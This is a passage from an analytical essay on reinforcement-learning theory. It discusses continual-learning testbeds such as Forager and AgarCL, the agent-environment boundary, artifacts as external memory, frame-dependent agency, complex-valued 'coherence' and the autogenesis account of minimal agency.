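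Smaller tasks in the same arena show how much episodes can help. When pellets lay along a square path and each episode started the agent on it, all three algorithms did about as well as a person. Without these resets, none succeeded. An agent that wandered off and lost sight of the path had trouble finding it again.

Forager, the testbed that Tang and colleagues built, is much simpler and runs much faster. The agent walks around a grid that wraps at the edges, collecting good mushrooms and avoiding bad ones, and sees only the squares near it. In one task, a hidden schedule changes the values of the mushrooms every 250,000 steps. Tang and colleagues compared several learners with a search program that knows where every mushroom is and what it is worth:

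| Learner | Result over 10 million steps |
|---|---|
| DQN | Well below the search program, with a slight decline |
| PPO | Gets much worse as the changes accumulate |
| PPO with weights pulled toward their starting values | No decline, but still well below the search program |
| PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step | Very close to the search program |

PPO's decline is an example of loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. Most research on continual learning has concentrated on preventing this. Preventing it helped here, but adding memory helped more. But memory is not a general solution. Adding a different recurrent network to PPO helped little in AgarCL, where Mohamed and colleagues suspect the main obstacles are exploration and long delays between actions and their effects.

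Forager's hardest task never stops introducing new mushroom species. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and one with a different color and reward replaces it. Every version of PPO stopped improving early and performed worse than the search programs, even the one that could see no farther than the learners. The search programs have access to the current rewards, though, so they are a demanding standard.

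Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize the usual practice of testing many settings over an agent's full lifetime and then reporting the best one over the same lifetime, because the designer is in effect choosing settings based on experience the agent has not yet had. Tang and colleagues tuned their learners on the first tenth of the run in most experiments, and Mohamed and colleagues used settings from a shorter task.

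Neither team used deviation regret, even though Elelimy and Martha White, who co-wrote the regret paper, also worked on Forager. Both teams wanted to compare algorithms, and deviation regret can't be used for that. Mohamed and colleagues instead score agents by total reward, and Tang and colleagues by average reward over a lifetime.

### Would a large enough MDP do?

A defender of the usual foundations can say that none of this requires a new formalism, because the designer can add whatever is missing to the state, as with the corridor's moving goal. In the forecaster's case, that would be the season. If the state is the entire history, every history process is an MDP with a very large number of states.

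This reply is mathematically correct, and the critics' own work supports it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that their embedded agent is equivalent to one facing a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states. In Elelimy and colleagues' formalism, an agent is a fixed function from histories to actions, so one can describe even endless learning as following a single, very complicated policy. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with their theorem about changing the basis. The reply thus shows that MDPs can describe continual learning. It also gives designers a reason to look for a missing variable before they conclude that the world is unpredictable.

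But an MDP loses much of its usefulness when each state is a full history, because no state ever repeats. With only two actions and two possible observations, there are about a trillion histories of twenty steps. An optimal policy may exist, but the agent can't store it or learn it by repetition. The larger MDP also doesn't help the designer decide what a limited agent should remember or how quickly it should adapt.

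Forager provides some evidence for both sides. Tang and colleagues froze their learners halfway through the task with the hidden schedule. Among the frozen learners, PPO with memory and DQN with a simple record of recent rewards did better than those without memory, so a better state partly replaced relearning. But even PPO with the recurrent network, the best learner in the task, did much worse once it could no longer update its policy.

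## What an agent is and where it ends

In Forager, PPO with a recurrent network kept its memory inside the network. If the game had allowed it, the agent could have stored some of that information outside the network, for instance by leaving marks on the ground. Whether those marks would count as the agent's memory depends on where its designer draws the line between agent and environment.

Researchers have no agreed model of an agent that would settle this, which was the first complaint Abel and colleagues made in *Three Dogmas*. According to Hadi, Abel showed one candidate at the journal club, a "bounded agent" with a limited set of internal states, a rule that updates the state, and a policy that chooses an action from it. Gopnik added that theories and causal maps compress a very long history into a manageable number of states. Abel's model describes how an agent works internally, but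 someone must first decide where the agent's boundary is.

### Moving the line

The coffee robot in the corridor must go left from B the first time and right the second. It can do this with one bit of memory in its chip, or it can drop a pebble on B as it first leaves and follow the rule "go left from B if there is no pebble, and right if there is". The robot makes the same trip either way, but its policy uses memory in the first case and depends only on what the robot sees in the second.

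Reward computation can also fall on either side of the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto place it in the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's casing or an animal's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. By this convention, a mouse's reward circuits belong to its environment. If we draw the boundary around the whole mouse instead, the reward becomes the mouse's own, and wireheading becomes something the mouse does to itself. Moving the boundary changes less for a robot with a reward chip, because an engineer wrote the chip's program either way. So the origin of a reward partly determines whose goal it expresses.

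The line between agent and environment affects even quantities that textbooks treat as well defined. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that plays Atari games and shrinks each screen before passing it to a neural network. One can count the shrinking as part of either the environment or the agent, and the program runs identically either way. But when two screens look the same once shrunk, the best policy for an agent that receives full screens may treat them differently, while an agent that receives shrunken screens can't. The optimal policy and its value therefore depend on where the line is drawn. The average return of any given policy doesn't, since one can measure it by running the policy.

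Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and a single action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The agent estimates 0.5 for both. These estimates are each wrong by 0.5 if the agent's input includes which situation it is in, but exactly right if the environment merges the two situations before the agent sees them. The program, the data and the only available action are the same in both versions. But because the errors differ, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 in the merged version and only −0.5 in the other. The second guarantee is useless, since rewards are never negative.

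The boundary between an agent and its environment may also move as the agent learns. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, someone learning to drive chooses how far to turn the wheel and watches what the car does, while an experienced driver chooses to turn left.

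### Does agency depend on a frame?

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which can be part of how the person acts and observes or just an object, depending on the activity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues report in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that Anna Harutyunyan used this example in an unpublished 2020 note, *What is an agent?*, to point out that one could plausibly include the stick in the agent or leave it out. Abel and colleagues extend the argument from the agent's boundary to agency itself, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal.

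They start from four conditions, due largely to a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and co-authors, and argue that nobody can check any of them without first making a choice. Together, these choices form a reference frame:

| Condition for agency | What one has to choose first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | The person, with or without the stick |
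| It is the source of its own actions | The variables in a causal model | A bird flaps its wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall |
| It has a goal | A test for meaningful goals | A thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20° |
| It adapts its behavior to pursue the goal | Which changes in behavior count | A fixed policy responds to its input, but always in the same way |

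The condition about goals is the most important. If every action earns a reward of 0, every policy is optimal, so any behavior is consistent with maximizing that reward. We need a further principle to say that a thermostat has a goal and a rock doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking whether it is useful to explain the system's behavior by its goals.

Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that people make these choices, often without noticing. Their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. Assuming that a chess program wants to win helps to predict its moves, while assuming that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to the explanation from gravity. If we choose between frames by how useful they are, the choice depends on what an observer wants to know, but some frames are still better than others.

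The comparison with physics is also incomplete. A passenger's speed depends on the reference frame, but physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and they know which quantities are the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues have no such rule yet, and they leave the mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim to later work. Jiang's finding about the return of a given policy provides one example of the constants such a theory would need.

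Researchers in the field use the word "agent" in widely different ways. The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include lamps and corporations. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling a trained network a "policy", so that researchers don't assume it is an agent before finding out which training methods produce agents.

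### Footprints as memory

The pebble on square B is an example of what Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an artifact. An observation o is an artifact of another observation o′ if seeing o guarantees that the agent saw o′ earlier:

P(O_t′ = o′ | O_t = o) = 1 for some earlier time t′

Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. Whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before.

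They prove that a history H containing an artifact can lose one observation without becoming any less useful for predicting the next one. If H′ is the shorter history, then

I(O_t+1; H) = I(O_t+1; H′)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. The artifact already implies the observation that was dropped, so remembering both is redundant. A history with several artifacts of different observations can lose one observation for each.

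This definition covers much more than footprints and notes. In the corridor, an agent that starts on A can reach C only from B, so if it sees C, it must have just seen B. Square C is therefore an artifact of B, although nobody left a mark there. The theorem is about redundancy in experience, and marks are one source of that redundancy.

In the experiments, agents learned to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each with a faint pattern of its own. Reaching the goal earned 1 and everything else earned 0, so total reward counts successful trips. Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights that a simple Q-learning agent had for each action, and compared plain grids with grids that had a visible path. These are the averages over 30 runs:

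| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Random path | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,085 |

Martin and colleagues say that an agent has moved memory into its environment when it does at least as well with a path as a larger agent does without one. When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 weights easily beat one with 64 weights and no path, and matched one with 400. Agents that used neural networks also usually did better with the path, though by less. A network with three layers of 16 units reached the goal 4,313 times with the path and 3,658 times without it, while a network twice as wide reached it 4,179 times without the path.

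However, the large effect is hard to interpret as memory, because the experimenters drew the shortest path, which showed the agent where to go rather than where it had been. The agents with fewer weights also saw less. An agent with 16 weights received only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, smaller than a single grid square, so without a path it must have had great trouble telling places apart. Random paths and geometric landmarks also helped some agents, probably because they made places easier to recognize.

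The agent's own trail is the fairest test, because the agent both leaves the information and uses it. The trail raised average performance at every size, but only the agent with 256 weights passed the statistical test, by outperforming the agent with 400 weights and no trail. That was a weak baseline, since it also did worse than the agent with 256 weights and no trail. This is some evidence that a trail can replace memory inside the agent, but the effect is modest.

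Martin and colleagues emphasize that nobody rewarded the agents for leaving or following trails. The environment drew the trail automatically, and ordinary reward learning was enough for the agents to benefit from it. They suggest that a well-chosen environment might sometimes improve performance as much as a larger network would. The result depends on where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. They count even a robot's camera as part of its environment, because the designer chooses it. If one counted the trail as part of the agent, the agent would need just as much memory but would keep some of it in the trail.

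### Agents that build their own state

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* draws a more radical lesson from notes and trails, that we need a theory in which agent and environment shape each other. Harutyunyan and colleagues start from agents that have to build their own state from what they observe, with no guarantee that it will ever be Markov. The usual approach assumes that a perfect state exists and that the agent has to estimate it. *Embedded Agency* had likewise objected to the picture of an agent cleanly separated from its environment.

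They are particularly interested in actions that make a situation easier to deal with. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh called such actions "spatial", and gave the example of rearranging a workspace before starting work. Even expert Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen when they could do it in their heads. In a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.

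Harutyunyan and colleagues claim that reward maximization poorly explains actions such as writing a note. Writing the note brings no immediate reward, and when the state isn't Markov, the note's later usefulness appears largely as noise in the Bellman equation.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a sign tells an agent which of two doors hides a reward of 1, but the agent must choose a door later, when the sign is out of sight. For a cost of 0.1, it can copy the sign onto a slate that it will see at the doors. The average rewards, without discounting, are:

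| | Writes on the slate | Doesn't write |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned to read the slate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hasn't learned to read it | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At first the agent can't read the slate, so it chooses a door at random and learns that writing is a waste. If it then stops writing, it will never learn to read. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually escape this trap, but that might take a long time, and real tasks can require many such preparations in a row.

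Harutyunyan and colleagues argue well that agents learn spatial actions poorly from reward. Their conclusion that intelligent behavior requires a second principle doesn't follow as easily, because the slate is worth using only because it raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. They anticipate this objection and reply that an action can increase reward without being driven by it. That distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether what drives the action is a new principle or just a better way to explore. Martin and colleagues' agents learned from reward alone to use trails, though they never had to decide to leave a trail.

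### Coherence as an angle

The second principle is coherence, a drive toward a good fit between agent and environment. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe it as moving from confusion to clarity, as when Otto finds the address in his notebook. They distinguish it from avoiding surprise, which an agent could do by staying in a dark room forever. A coherent agent is supposed to gain from resolving confusion, which would give it a reason to face more of it.

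To express this mathematically, they start from a standard way of computing value. The agent describes its situation by numbers called features, written φ, and multiplies each by a weight w. The value is the sum of the products. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the features as how the environment appears and the weights as what the agent values. They then let both be complex numbers, each of which has a size and an angle, called its phase. For one feature and one weight, the product is

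w\*φ = |w||φ| [cos(θ_φ − θ_w) + i sin(θ_φ − θ_w)]

where w\* is w with its angle reversed, |w| and |φ| are the sizes, and θ_w and θ_φ are the angles. Coherence means that the two angles match. The imaginary part, the one multiplied by i, measures how far the agent is from coherence, and they call it "epistemic torque".

Suppose the weight has size 2 and the feature has size 3:

| Difference between the angles | Real part | Imaginary part |
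|---|---|---|
| 60° | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 6 × 0.87 = 5.2 |
| 30° | 6 × 0.87 = 5.2 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| 0° | 6 | 0 |

The agent still tries to maximize the real part. It can do this by acting to get more reward or by bringing the angles together. Here, closing a gap of 60° doubles the real part from 3 to 6, even though the agent has received no reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues see this as a solution to the problem of the slate, because the agent would gain value as soon as it had organized its surroundings.

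They also use the formula to interpret Otto's notebook. If the weight and the feature match in both size and angle, the product is simply |w|², and one can no longer tell which part came from the agent and which from the environment. (The paper states the condition as w = φ\*, but by its own formula it should be w = φ.)

### Is coherence just another reward?

Designers often give agents auxiliary rewards, such as a bonus for exploring. Harutyunyan and colleagues insist that coherence is different, because a bonus would only add another trade-off. In their conference abstract, they describe the change as moving the reward function from real to complex numbers. But in the paper itself they make the features, weights and values complex without ever defining a complex reward, so the proposal has to be judged by its effect on value.

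We can write a complex number as a pair of real numbers, so the weight above is (2, 0) and the feature, at 60°, is (1.5, 2.6). The real part of their product is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 2.6 = 3, which is how a standard agent with two real features would compute a value. An agent that chose actions by the real part alone would therefore be a standard agent with twice as many features. Anything new has to come from a rule for using the imaginary part, and the paper has no such rule yet.

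The formula also doesn't connect the imaginary part to missing information. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that the imaginary part disappears when agent and environment interact in a Markov way, but it is always zero if all the features and weights are real, as in nearly every existing system. The coffee robot that observes only its position would count as perfectly coherent, even though its state isn't Markov and doesn't determine which way it should go. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that real observations can't be fully aligned in such cases, but this requires a further assumption about how the angles arise.

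Aligning the angles can also make the forecast inaccurate. If the agent's true expected return is 3, an estimate of 6 is wrong, however well the angles match. Ordinary learning would bring the estimate back to 3, perhaps by shrinking the weight from 2 to 1, which would undo the increase meant to encourage the agent to tidy its workspace. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal disrupts the usual Bellman mechanics and leave fixing this to future work.

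If the increase did survive, it would work much like a bonus. Suppose the agent gains 3 whenever it aligns the angles and loses 3 whenever they drift apart. Apart from an adjustment for discounting, this is one of Ng's potential-based bonuses, which leave the best policy unchanged. If the agent instead gains more from restoring alignment than it loses when alignment breaks, it could accumulate gains by repeatedly confusing itself and recovering. In both cases, a designer could get the same behavior by adding an ordinary reward, so the mathematics so far doesn't make coherence a different drive from reward maximization, though it may be a different idea.

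*Density-Matrix Reinforcement Learning* (Ho, 2026) uses a similar vocabulary and shows what a more exact result might look like. It stores a policy as a matrix, with action probabilities on the diagonal and numbers called coherences elsewhere. Coherences describe how actions relate to each other and have nothing to do with fitting an environment. Ho identifies settings in which they change the outcome. In one, two policies both give each of two actions a probability of 0.5, but one policy earns 0 on average and the other earns 1.

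These numbers arise if an action is a pair (x, y) with x² + y² = 1 and its reward is 2xy. Choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by coin flip always earns 0, while the blend (0.71, 0.71) earns 1. An ordinary agent that could choose any such pair would also find the blend, but the example does show what the extra numbers do.

### Adaptation without an objective

Hamidi and Deacon take a different route to the agent, through biology. They first try to explain what "adaptation" could mean if it isn't a search for the best solution. Evolution, they argue, has two engines. One improves fitness, and the other produces variety without aiming at anything. The second works in three ways:

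- Organisms escape competition by moving into new niches.
- They change their environment, which then changes what helps them survive.
- They only have to be good enough to survive and reproduce, so many different designs can last.

Some algorithms already use these ideas. Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. Davidson and colleagues used one to invent games. In AMIGo, another system, a "teacher" learns to set goals for a "student", so the student's tasks change as it improves. Hamidi and Deacon think such methods prepare an agent for surprises its designer did not include in the MDP.

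Evolution normally takes many generations, while a reinforcement learning agent learns within one lifetime. Hamidi and Deacon use the immune system as an example of evolution within a lifetime. It generates cells with partly random receptors and multiplies the ones that recognize an invader. Some neuroscientists have proposed that brains similarly copy, vary and select patterns of activity. If so, a brain could evolve new behavior, or even new reward functions, during a single life. These theories haven't been widely adopted, but the argument about algorithms doesn't depend on them.

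This answers part of Hadi's complaint that adaptation was too vague, because it ties the word to a definite mechanism and existing algorithms. It is less clear how to judge whether an agent is adapting well. Variety alone isn't enough evidence, since an agent that did something random every day would also produce plenty of it.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that biological goals violate two of Bowling and colleagues' axioms. They say completeness fails because evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. But completeness concerns the preferences of one agent, so it doesn't require ranking organisms against each other. If an organism's goal is just to survive, its preferences are complete, with survival ranked above death, and a reward can express them.

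Hamidi and Deacon base their argument about independence on drives with lethal limits, such as body temperature. They model these limits as constraints on expected values, like the delivery robot's energy budget. Such constraints do violate the axiom, but an animal dies when its actual temperature goes too high, not when its expected temperature does. If the state includes temperature, a penalty for dying is an ordinary reward. Their argument would need an animal that cares about averages over the lives it might have led.

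### Why they turn to the origin of life

Hamidi and Deacon argue that an artificial agent's standard of success is "borrowed, not generated", because its reward comes from an engineer. Adding a reward for curiosity only gives the agent a second goal that the engineer designed. In animals, one can trace rewards to the body's setpoints and setpoints to evolution. But Hamidi and Deacon do not think evolution explains agency, because evolution already requires things that maintain and copy themselves. To find out where goals ultimately come from, they therefore ask how such things first arose.

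Some orderly structures, such as a candle flame, form because energy flows through them. But a flame uses up what keeps it going and does nothing to preserve itself. Hamidi and Deacon want a system whose activity maintains the conditions for its own survival, and Deacon's theory of autogenesis describes one.

The simplest version resembles a virus that needs no host. It combines two chemical processes:

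1. Several kinds of molecule speed up one another's production. Alone, they would use up their raw materials and drift apart.
2. A product of these reactions assembles itself into a container, which traps the molecules and stops the reactions from running out of control.

If the container breaks, the reactions can start again and rebuild it. The way the two processes constrain each other lasts through these cycles, more than any particular molecule does. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this system has a boundary between itself and everything else, and that it can succeed or fail at persisting by a standard that no designer gave it. In their account, heredity comes later, when molecules such as RNA take over preserving the pattern.

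This challenges the claim that agency depends on a frame. Hamidi and Deacon use the same 2009 definition of agency as Abel and colleagues, but they think a self-maintaining system meets that definition whether or not anyone is observing it. The container is a good reason to draw the boundary in one place instead of another. But an observer still has to decide that persisting is the system's goal and not merely something it does. The same chemistry would be equally consistent with a goal of turning raw materials into containers. So the theory makes one frame more natural than others but doesn't remove the need for a frame.

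It also sets a standard that AlphaGo fails, since AlphaGo does nothing to maintain the computers it runs on. That may be the right conclusion if the question is whether a system has goals of its own, but it matters much less for predicting what a system will do, because a system can pursue a goal it was given very effectively. Hamidi and Deacon call their minimal agency necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency, and they admit that they haven't shown how a process like autogenesis could start evolution in a brain.

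### What one could build or test

Jiang's work on the boundary between agent and environment has the firmest results. He proves a performance guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns values from a fixed set of data, and the guarantee stays the same wherever one draws the boundary. It replaces conditions on individual states with conditions on averages. One can in principle check these averages against data, though checking all of them could take enormous computation.

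Martin and colleagues' idea can already be tested by removing the marks and measuring how much larger the agent has to be to do as well. A stronger test would let agents choose whether to leave marks, ideally with a small penalty for doing so, and give agents of every size the same view. If small agents then left marks despite the penalty and large ones didn't, the marks would clearly be serving as memory.

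The claim that agency depends on a frame has not yet led to any predictions or algorithms. Abel's later work may bring it closer to measurement. In his journal club talk, he previewed a definition of adaptation based on how much an agent's observations can influence its behavior or the content of its mind. Experiments could refute the chemical claims of autogenesis, but nobody has derived a learning algorithm from the theory. The algorithms that Hamidi and Deacon recommend come from earlier research on open-ended evolution and don't depend on any theory of how life began.

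Harutyunyan and colleagues have not yet offered an algorithm or experiment. The slate would be a good first test. An agent with complex-valued features should learn to write on it sooner than an ordinary agent with twice as many real features and the same opportunities to explore. To run the comparison, someone would first have to specify how the imaginary part changes what the agent does.
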